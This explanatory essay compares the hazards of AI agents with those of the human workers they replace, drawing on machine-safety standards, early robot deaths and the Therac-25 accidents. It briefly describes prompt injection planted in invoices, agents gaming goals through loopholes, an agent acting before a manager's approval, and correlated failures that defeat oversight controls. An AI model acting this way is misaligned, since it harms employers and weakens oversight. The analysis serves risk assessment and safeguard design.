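# Hazards that AI agents introduce and the human workers they replace did not pose

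## What it means for automation to introduce a hazard

An introduced hazard is a danger that a job acquires when an automated system takes it over from a person. The job's other dangers stay the same, except for a few that automation removes. Engineers first encountered introduced hazards with factory machines, and now encounter them in offices where companies use AI agents for work such as answering customers, changing software and paying bills. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can call and estimated the use of each kind from download counts. The share of use going to tools that change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

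### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from machine safety. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic standard for machine designers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. An unguarded saw blade is a hazard even if nobody touches it. A cut hand is the harm, and the risk depends on how often hands come near the blade and how deeply it cuts. Designers following the standard assume that a hazard will eventually lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures.

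Harm in that standard means physical injury or damage to health, which is too narrow for office work. ISO's standard for medical devices, quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), also counts damage to property or the environment. For office work, harm must also include corrupted records, services that stop and lost money, such as a payment sent to the wrong account.

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through tools or machinery, observes the result and continues. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it repeats this cycle of planning, acting and observing. In the agents the paper studies, a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text) does the planning, and a surrounding program turns its output into actions and feeds the results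 back to it. Because an agent is software, an organisation can run many copies of it at once, each with its own task and its own record of what it has done.

An interlock is a device or rule, separate from the thing it restrains, that makes a dangerous action impossible until a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not heat with its door open. In a payments office, the equivalent is a banking system that refuses any transfer above a set sum until a second person approves it. A written instruction telling an agent to respect the limit is weaker, because it works only if the agent follows it. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers of agent products, who typically relied on such instructions. One worried that the constraints "are not really constraints" because the rules could be violated.

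A safe state is the condition a system goes into when something goes wrong. For a machine, that usually means stopped and without power. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, likewise recommends that an AI agent should stop in uncertain situations and pass the matter to a human reviewer. For payments, the safe state is to leave the money where it is, at least for a while, although failing to pay wages on payday also does harm.

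### One job, with the worker swapped

Automation introduces a hazard when an agent poses it and the person who previously did the same job did not. Other hazards carry over from the person to the agent, or disappear when the person is replaced. AI risk assessments often use the term marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Here the baseline is instead the person who used to do the work, and many complaints about agents also apply to that person.

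A payments clerk receives suppliers' invoices, checks each against an order, enters the amount and the account number, and releases the money. A company might replace ten such clerks with ten copies of one agent.

Both human clerks and AI agents pose the hazard of paying a supplier the wrong amount. A clerk may type 5,100 for 1,500, and an agent may take the figure from the wrong line. In both cases one supplier receives the wrong sum, and comparing the payment with the order catches the error. If the agent errs half as often as the clerk did, the risk has fallen, but the hazard is the same and needs the same check.

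Automation removes fatigue, in that an agent's accuracy does not fall because it has worked ten hours at the end of a quarter. Reid and colleagues note that language-model agents tend to lose track of a task as the text they are working from grows long, which distantly resembles fatigue, but the cause is different and rest does not fix it. Laziness is a harder case. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), an economic model of which workers a firm replaces, assumes that people may shirk and that AI never does. This is a reasonable simplification, and probably true of plain idleness. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns of agents that meet the letter of a goal through a loophole, such as one told to keep a system running that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent scored on invoices cleared per hour could clear them without checking them, and its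 employer would have trouble telling this from shirking.

Suppose a large supplier redesigns its invoice so that the balance carried forward appears where the amount due used to be. Among ten clerks, one or two misread it, and another notices the change and asks a colleague about it. Ten copies of one agent are liable to misread it in the same way and overpay every invoice in the new layout within the hour. An auditor who samples one payment in fifty the next morning finds the problem after the money has gone. Automation introduces this hazard, because a clerk could have made any one of these errors but not all of them at once, before anybody had a reason to look. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that agents can act differently on identical prompts, so a few of the copies might read the new layout correctly. For the same reason, a copy that read it correctly in a test may misread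 it at work.

Some hazards are hard to classify as old or new. Fraudsters sent forged invoices to clerks long before agents existed, and an agent that accepts a forgery makes the same mistake a clerk could. But an attacker can also put instructions to the agent in the text it reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent may carry them out. A clerk who found a line at the foot of an invoice ordering its reader to change the supplier's bank details would more likely report it than obey. Prompt injection counts as an introduced hazard because it is a different kind of deception, whereas a change only in how often something happens counts as a change in risk.

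In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to survey such hazards more broadly, because they thought existing lists of AI risks missed those that agents bring to particular jobs. They had a language model generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks from a US government database of occupations. When an agent assisted a worker, the scenarios tended to involve harm to the worker, such as fading skills. When it did the task alone, they tended to involve operational failures and financial losses, which is consistent with the clerk example. Forty-five workers rated scenarios from their own jobs at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. These ratings measure what people in those jobs find believable and are little evidence of how often such things occur.

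### What employers get from people without asking

Many office controls rest on facts about people that no procedure mentions, because they were always true.

Human workers have had different educations, so a badly designed form will not mislead every clerk who uses it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that agents' errors are more correlated than people's, which would make a firm that relies on agents more fragile.

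Workers' slowness also limits the losses they can cause. A clerk who releases forty payments a day, each capped at $10,000, can lose at most $400,000 a day, even though no written rule sets that total. An agent that releases forty payments a minute can lose as much in one minute without exceeding the cap on any payment.

People hesitate when an instruction looks wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machine agents in tasks where they could profit by cheating. People were more likely to induce cheating when they could do so without asking for it explicitly. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), the study also found that machine agents carried out fully unethical instructions much more readily than human delegates did. If that holds at work, staff reluctance has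 been acting as a safeguard that no one listed. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an imagined case in which a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, whereas a technician might have asked why the logs needed cleaning up.

Hesitation also matters in honest work, where it often means recognising that a decision belongs to someone else. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents as employees of a simulated company. They passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work and 69.7% of those on organisational conduct. In one run, the agent rebuilt an advertising schedule and told everyone concerned, but it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. Human professionals did 27 of the same tasks, but the conditions favoured the agents because the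 people were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than real time. It is harder to set up a comparison with experienced employees, the people agents would actually replace.

Fear of dismissal also deters human workers from misconduct. An audit trail works partly because employees know that someone may read it. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are transient and that neither dismissal nor liability can deter them. The people who deploy an agent can still be deterred, because they can lose their jobs or be taken to court, but they are not present when the agent makes a payment.

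After a loss, a manager can question the clerks one at a time and compare their accounts. Comparing accounts from ten copies of an agent is much less useful, because the copies share whatever blind spot caused the loss. If several different agents handled the payment, the Australian Signals Directorate expects fragmented logs and chains of small decisions to make it difficult to tell which component went wrong. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls a group of agents a "partial organizational analogue" because it shares some practical problems with a human organisation but lacks the motivation, identity and accountability on which human organisations rest.

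### Whether the old controls stretch

The main dispute is over how much of this requires new practices. One view is that organisations already know how to get reliable work out of unreliable people and need only extend the same practices to agents. These include limiting each person's permissions, separating duties so that nobody can both initiate and approve a payment, and keeping audit trails. The Australian Signals Directorate comes close to this view. It wants organisations to handle agents within their established security frameworks because AI systems run on the same hardware, software and networks as other computer systems and face many of the same threats.

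Its own procurement example supports the case. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate. A competent auditor would have objected to giving a human clerk that much access for the same reasons.

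The opposing view is that those practices depend on assumptions that do not hold for agents, because agents can be copied, act quickly and are not deterred. Stein argues that agents' actions are often faster and more alike than the human actions they replace, and that a fault in one widely used model affects every agent built on it. Even the Australian Signals Directorate concedes that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

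Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argue in an August 2026 report for the Australian government that some hazards of AI agents resemble those of human workers and others are new. Minimum permissions, separated duties, audit trails and supplier checks have strong human analogies, so they recommend that organisations extend their existing practices in these areas. They class other failures as "genuinely new". A failure can cascade faster than a person can intervene, and reviewers who work at human pace fall behind. One flaw can repeat identically across every copy made from a single specification. Deterrents do not apply to agents, and messages between agents can drift into forms that people cannot follow. The report calls for new scientific work and infrastructure to address these failures.

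Employees who train from the same faulty manual make the same mistake, so the claim that identical flaws at scale have no analogue in a workforce of independently minded employees is a little too strong. But the error spreads slowly and unevenly among them, because they read the manual at different times, some misremember it, and sooner or later one of them questions it.

Controls also do not divide neatly into old and new, because a single control can rest on several assumptions. A ban on paying unlisted accounts works the same way on an agent as on a clerk. A limit on each payment carries over only if someone adds a limit on the total per hour. An audit trail still serves as a record, but it loses most of its deterrent effect. Separation of duties is the most doubtful control, because it protects a company only if the second party is unlikely to share the first one's error. The Australian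 Signals Directorate recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adds a human approver when the stakes are high. If the approving agents run on the same model as the agent that proposed the payment, their agreement provides much less protection than it appears to. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest using different models for the two roles.

The answer determines how much of the clerk's job an agent can do. Lee and colleagues found that developers lacked mature controls for agents and often limited the risk by reducing the autonomy that made the product useful. The Australian Signals Directorate is confident in established frameworks but would still restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying suppliers seems unlikely to qualify.

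### The state of the evidence

There is little evidence from the field. Bengio and colleagues state that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together, but that empirical evidence of this in deployed systems "remains limited". Stein likewise calls the dangers of large-scale replacement mostly theoretical. Both judgements date from early 2026.

Low exposure partly explains why there are few recorded cases of errors cascading from agent to agent or of several agents making the same error. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and that agents that dealt with customers worked within tight limits. This explains the shortage of cascading errors better than the shortage of shared ones, because agents that never communicate can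 still misread the same invoice. Underreporting may better explain the shortage of shared errors. La Malfa and colleagues, who drew 222 workplace incidents from three public databases, point out that such databases hold only harms that somebody noticed and made public. Companies have little reason to disclose mistakes such as overpaying a supplier a thousand times in an hour.

Researchers have studied the failures of conventional software and earlier forms of AI for decades. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how far the findings from that research apply to agents built on language models.

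## How machine safety contains a hazard: guards, interlocks and stops

Factory robots gave engineers early experience of the hazards that arise when a machine replaces a worker. A person who lifts castings out of a mould moves at human speed and usually notices a colleague in the way. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) pointed out that a robot arm carries a great deal of kinetic energy, moves automatically and has no casing around it. The researchers' employer, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had already warned that a robot often needs more room than a person doing the same task.

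### The first deaths

Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a five-storey automated system built by Litton Industries stored castings and fetched them with one-ton carts. In January 1979 the system was giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, according to trial testimony in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983). Williams climbed into the racks to get the parts himself, and a cart that was still running struck him from behind. Nobody found his body for half an hour, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026).

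The system had a lockout, a means of holding the machine off while someone is inside. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Litton alleged that the lockout was off when Ford let Williams in, and that Ford had not sent him to the training Litton provided. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) also records Litton's claim that Ford had agreed to let nobody inside unless the lockout was on. Both courts refused on legal grounds to make Ford reimburse Litton, so neither decided whether these allegations were true. The family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. On either side's account, a person could walk into the racks while the carts were running. A jury found Litton negligent and awarded $10 million,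 and Litton later settled for less without admitting fault.

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. Opening the fence around the robot he was repairing would have cut its power, but Urada climbed over it. The fence's switch could not detect a person inside, so the robot still had power. Urada accidentally started it, and it crushed him. Hackaday reports that his colleagues did not know how to turn the robot off, although opening the fence would have stopped it.

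Sanderson and colleagues investigated the death of a die-cast operator in the United States in July 1984. They called it the country's first publicly documented robot death, presumably because they did not class Ford's storage system as a robot. Safety rails with an interlocked gate stood around the machine, but they left gaps 32 and 19 inches wide. The operator went in with an air hose, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor. The company had installed a steel post to stop the arm if it swung out of control, and the rear of the robot pinned him against this post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed its programmed movement. The operator of the next machine came to look only after hearing the hose hiss for ten to fifteen minutes. The dead man had finished the manufacturer's training course three weeks earlier, which had warned him against entering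 while the robot was running.

Sanderson and colleagues compared his death with four in Japan, one of them apparently Urada's. All five workers were experienced. Each went in to fix something that seemed wrong, and each got past an existing safety measure, deliberately or not. The robots struck them from behind and pushed them against other equipment. Five cases are few, but the pattern is plausible because automation had taken over the ordinary work and left people to handle the interruptions, which took them inside the fence. More deaths followed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a Japanese Labor Ministry official counted ten deaths over nine years, six of them after unexpected movements. Hackaday reports at least 61 deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015.

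### Design first, guards second, warnings last

ISO 12100, the basic machine safety standard, sets the order in which designers must deal with a hazard. ISO kept that order in its October 2025 draft revision of the standard.

The first step is to design the hazard out. A designer can make the gap between two moving parts wide enough for a hand to pass through safely or too narrow for a hand to enter. Making a machine's arm lighter, slower or weaker reduces the injury it can cause, and placing the lubrication points outside the danger zone removes a reason to enter it. Only this step can eliminate a hazard. If the hazard remains, the second step is to put guards and protective devices between it and people. The third is to tell users about any remaining risk through instructions, warnings and training.

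ISO bases the order on how each kind of measure fails. A property of the machine is likely to stay effective, but even a well-designed guard can break or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions. Designers are therefore not allowed to use a warning in place of a guard they could have fitted. The operator who died in 1984 had received training and verbal warnings and had fifteen years of experience. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt is likewise a third-step measure.

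After each step the designer must check whether the measure has created a new hazard, as the steel post did in 1984, and consider why someone might want to get around it. The draft lists the usual incentives, such as a guard that slows production, is awkward to use or prevents a necessary task. Sanderson and colleagues warned that fences do not always keep people out, because employees sometimes climb over them when they could use the gate. They added that some European countries were moving towards less guarding, to avoid a false sense of security. ISO instead asks for guards that interfere with the work as little as possible, so that people have less reason to defeat them. The draft also cautions against inferring a low risk from a small number of past accidents, and that caution applies where AI agents have a short record.

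### From the closed gate to the locked-off machine

Suppose a robot works inside a fence with one gate. ISO 12100 sets out how an interlocked gate should behave, and ISO 14119 covers the interlocking devices in detail. While the gate is open, the robot's dangerous movements cannot start. Closing the gate allows these movements, but someone must still press the start button. If anyone opens the gate while the robot is running, a switch on the gate triggers a stop.

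If the switch relies on a spring to open its contacts, they may stick, and the robot would then keep running with the gate open. Designers can avoid this with a rigid link, so that the moving gate forces the contacts apart. ISO also requires that the failure or loss of any part of the interlock either stop the machine or prevent it from starting. This rule is demanding, since most equipment just loses a function when a part breaks.

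An interlock that only commands a stop is not enough for a machine that coasts. A large saw blade might spin for ten seconds after losing power, and a worker can open a gate and reach it in two. Guard locking solves this by bolting the gate until the worker has requested a stop and the machine has come to rest. The gate must be closed and locked again before the machine can run. A bolted gate could trap somebody inside, so designers must also provide for escape and rescue, for example by letting people move parts of the machine by hand after an emergency stop. In 1984 the dead man's co-workers tried repeatedly to free him with the robot's hand-held controller, and succeeded only after fetching another controller from a second robot.

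Some tasks, such as teaching a robot a new path, require a person inside the fence while the robot is under power. The worker holds an enabling switch, which usually has three positions: released, pressed halfway and squeezed hard. The robot can move only while the switch is held in the middle position, because a frightened person may either let go or clench. After a hard squeeze, the worker has to release the switch fully before the middle position works again. The switch belongs to a special operating mode that disables all other modes and allows only reduced-risk movement, typically at low speed. Sanderson and colleagues noted in 1986 that nobody had determined by experiment what a safe slow speed was. The international robot standard, ISO 10218, uses a limit of 250 millimetres per second.

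For most repairs, the machine should have no energy. Lockout has four stages in ISO 12100. Workers disconnect the machine from every power supply, lock the disconnecting switches in the off position, release or restrain stored energy, such as pressure in a hydraulic line or the weight of a raised arm, and then check that these steps have worked. In common practice, each worker fits a personal padlock and keeps the key, so that no colleague can restore the power too early. Lockout doesn't protect someone who enters without applying it, which is what Litton said Williams did. Some plants prevent this with a trapped key. The key to the gate comes free only when the power switch is off, and the switch cannot go back on until someone returns the key.

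The last rule concerns restarting. In one of the Japanese cases a man reactivated a robot before he was clear of it, and in another a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. Under ISO's rule, resetting a safeguard permits a restart but must not cause one. Someone has to give a separate start command from outside the danger zone, with a view of it. A worker can reset an emergency stop only where it was triggered, and a machine must not start by itself in a dangerous way when power returns. As a narrow exception, closing the guard on a machine with short cycles may start the next cycle, provided that nobody can fit between the guard and the hazard.

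### Stopping a machine, and why the red button comes last

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt. In a category 1 stop, the control system brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards so that the machine can hold its position and resume quickly.

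A category 0 stop relies on the fewest working parts, but it is not always the fastest or the safest. A heavy rotating drum may stop sooner if its motor brakes it, which requires power. A gripper that needs power to hold a steel block will drop it if the power fails, so ISO 12100 requires clamps and similar devices to keep working through a power interruption. A category 2 stop avoids these problems, but it leaves the power on, so a fault could set the machine moving again. Designers therefore have to work out the safe state for each machine.

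ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1 for that function. It treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, not a replacement for them, because the stop does nothing until a person notices the danger, understands it, reaches the button and presses it. Urada's colleagues were present but did not know what to do. Nobody was watching Williams or the operator in 1984. NIOSH responded by recommending that whenever someone has to work within a robot's range, a second worker should stand by, able to turn it off. That is sensible, but the second worker still needs time to react. ISO's 2025 draft adds that if a machine cannot stop quickly without creating further hazards, designers should question whether an emergency stop is the best solution.

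### How far away a safeguard must stand

ISO 13855 accounts for reaction time through distance. Chris Soranno, a standards manager at the sensor manufacturer SICK, explains in the company's *From theory to safe implementation* that the standard determines where safeguards must go so that operators cannot reach a hazard before it is under control.

Consider a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts one of them. It stands a distance S in front of a dangerous machine. A person walks through it towards the machine at speed K. The time from breaking the beam until the machine is at rest is T, which includes the sensor's response, the control system's response and the braking. In that time the person covers a distance of K × T, so S must be at least that long. A hand can also reach some way through the beams before it blocks one, and the designer adds an allowance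 C for this:

S = K × T + C

If the walking speed is 1,600 mm per second, the stopping time is half a second and C, the allowance for reaching through, is zero, then S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 0 = 800 mm. The curtain must be at least that far from the danger. In the 2010 edition, C is zero for a curtain that can detect an object 14 mm wide. For a curtain that detects only objects of 30 mm or more, C is 128 mm, which raises the distance to 928 mm.

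Now suppose the brakes wear and the stopping time grows to 0.8 seconds. The required distance becomes 1,280 mm, but the curtain is still at 800 mm. A person who walks through it reaches the machine after 0.5 seconds, 0.3 seconds before it stops. The safeguard has failed even though the curtain detected the person correctly and the stop command went out on time.

The third edition, which ISO published in November 2024, changes the notation to S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*. D<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance that C used to cover, and Z is any supplementary distance. If both are zero, the example still gives 800 mm. The new edition also requires designers to allow for a danger point that moves after someone triggers the safeguard, such as an arm that swings towards the person as it slows. It adds calculations for safeguards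 on mobile machines, where the distance between machine and person changes continually.

A safeguard works only if detection, decision and stopping together take less time than the hazard takes to reach its victim. To achieve this, designers can make the machine stop faster or move the safeguard further out. If the stopping time is long or erratic, or the machine cannot stop partway through a cycle, ISO 12100 advises against relying on a light curtain alone. A locked gate is then the better choice because it keeps the person out until the danger has passed. The same condition applies to financial harm. If a reviewer needs five minutes to notice a fault and halt an agent that releases forty payments a minute, 200 payments will have gone out.

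### What a failure rate claims

A safeguard must also work when someone needs it. ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, such as stopping a robot when its gate opens. The standard grades each function at one of five performance levels, from *a* to *e*, by how often it is likely to fail dangerously, which means failing in a way that leaves it unable to protect anyone. A gate switch fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count.

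| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average years of continuous running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1.1 to 11 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | under 0.1 | over 1,140 |

The level a function needs depends on the risk it has to reduce: how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The level it achieves depends on how long its components last, whether a second circuit can take over from the first, and how many faults the system itself detects before they cause harm.

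The 1,140-year figure describes a failure rate across a population, not the expected life of one gate switch. Among 1,140 such functions running continuously, about one a year would fail dangerously. An injury would follow only if somebody relied on the function before anyone discovered the fault. Makers calculate the rate from component data and the structure of the circuit, because such rare failures would take too long to observe.

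The calculation suits random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, which occur in different machines at different times. It is much less informative about systematic failures, which come from design or programming errors and recur under the same conditions. If a programming error makes a controller ignore the gate after midnight on a leap day, every machine with that controller is unprotected on the same night. The standard therefore deals with systematic failures and software largely through requirements on how people design, check and test a system. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine contributed to fatal overdoses.

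Duplicate circuits protect better than a single circuit if they fail independently, but one cause, such as electrical interference, can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and ISO 12100 suggests using different designs or technologies for the two circuits to prevent it. A performance level is a useful claim about one safety function on one machine if its assumptions hold. Multiplying it across a thousand identical machines gives the expected number of random failures, but not the likelihood that all the machines will fail together.

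### Robots and machines that change after sale

ISO revised its robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. One part applies to robot manufacturers and the other to those who integrate robots into complete systems. The new edition specifies in more detail which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. It separates robots into two classes, with lighter requirements for small, slow and weak ones, and it covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could lead to injury. It also includes an earlier specification on people and robots working in a shared space, with limits on the force and pressure of contact. The revised text uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of the popular "collaborative robot". The distinction matters because an arm gentle enough to bump into someone safely is no longer safe when it is holding a knife.

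Most of these rules assume that a machine will keep behaving as it did when its designer assessed it, but a machine that learns may not. ISO's draft revision of ISO 12100 adds unintended self-evolving behaviour of AI to the causes of malfunction, and it adds a requirement that designers define limits on the use of AI at the start. It also requires validation of any remote software update that could affect safety.

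The draft classifies a cybersecurity breach as another way to trigger existing hazards rather than as a new hazard, since a hijacked robot arm crushes people just as a faulty one does. By the same reasoning, prompt injection would be a new way to cause a wrong payment, which is an old hazard. This classification is reasonable for injuries from a machine, whose dangerous movements a designer can list in advance. It is less helpful for an agent with broad access to a company's systems, because an attacker who controls its instructions can choose among harms that nobody has listed.

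The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, puts similar concerns into law. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to its corrected text, applies from 20 January 2027. For machines with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour develops after sale. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space of movement, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep it for a year.

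The strictest requirement applies when a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as deciding whether a person is standing too close to a robot. The manufacturer cannot certify such a system alone and needs an independent body to assess it. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that finished learning in the factory and no longer changes. The regulation covers machinery, so it does not apply to an agent that pays invoices and controls no machine.

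## Software takes over the safeguards and people are left to watch, from 1983

Designers can also hand a machine's safety functions to software. In March 1983 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) analysed the safety of its new radiation machine, the Therac-25. Software in the machine did much of what hardware interlocks had done in the previous model. In the same year the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what automation leaves for people to do. She wrote about industrial plants, but her description soon applied to the Therac-25's operators too.

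### The Therac-25

The machine treated cancer with electrons or, for deeper tumours, with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed so much of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

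The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL relied more on software for these functions in the Therac-25 and chose not to duplicate all of the hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code from an older machine.

AECL's 1983 analysis left out programming errors. The company reasoned that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. The latter is true, but programming errors are systematic failures, which do not depend on wear. The company also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

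Eleven clinics in the United States and Canada installed the machine. Six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer that November |
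| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Skin grafts and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April 1987 |

The doses are uncertain because clinics that later simulated the faults got very different results. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*. She and Turner worked from lawsuits and regulators' files and could link specific software errors only to the last three overdoses.

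### Two software errors

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds.

The program ran several tasks at once, and they read the type of treatment at different times. One task had already read the "x" and begun setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but a programming error made it stop after the first of several short delays. Another task read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine now had beam settings for X-rays and a turntable set for electrons, and apparently no part of the program compared the two. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends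 on the order in which simultaneous operations finish.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could neither see nor hear him, because the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

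AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the fault. The clinic resumed treatment on 7 April, and four days later the fault recurred when the same operator made the same correction. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they found that the fault depended on how fast she typed. Hager had to practise before he could trigger it at will. Operators became more likely to trigger the fault as they gained experience and typed faster, but testers who typed slowly would never have found it.

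A counter error caused the second Yakima overdose. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran one routine several hundred times and added one to the counter each time. The program checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

In January 1987 the operator moved the turntable to a position meant only for aligning the patient with a light. He then gave the command to prepare for treatment just as the counter reached zero, and the beam came on with the turntable still in that position. AECL corrected the error by making the program set the counter to a fixed number instead of adding one to it.

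### The same error with hardware in the way

The Therac-20 contained the Tyler error too. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times in a week, and then ran without trouble for months. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that certain sequences of corrections caused the failures. Beginners entered these sequences because they made unusual mistakes and fixed them in unusual ways. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on each time, so the error was only a nuisance.

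The Therac-20 and Therac-25 are about as close to a controlled comparison as accidents allow. The Therac-20 had a circuit that did not depend on the program and could overrule it. On the Therac-25, the same program that had set the machine wrongly also checked the settings, and the overdose itself disabled the dose reading that should have revealed it. A safeguard must not share the failure of the thing it guards, and an AI agent that checks its own payments before releasing them breaks this rule.

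AECL first tried to fix faults one at a time. After the Hamilton overdose, it blamed a switch, although it could not make the switch fail, and announced that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Yakima's physicist later cited this figure to explain why the staff had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns. Leveson and Turner reject fixing faults one at a time, arguing that complex software always contains another error.

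The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached a similar view in 1987 and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of what the software is doing. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that he could not be certain anyone had found every software error, but was confident the added protections would prevent catastrophe. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the remaining hardware backups, which can take away their independence.

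### What automation leaves to the operator

With the interlocks gone, the Therac-25's operators were an important remaining safeguard, but they were in a poor position to catch errors. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all harmless. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had stopped paying attention to malfunctions. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. After most faults, she could press "P" to continue treatment up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

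*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills decline without use, so someone who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also fades when people rarely need it.

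It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly has no such preparation, and a remote operator called to one of many vehicles knows even less about the current situation.

Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Requiring them to write down readings does not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more information, the person cannot check those decisions as they are made. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given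 an impossible task".

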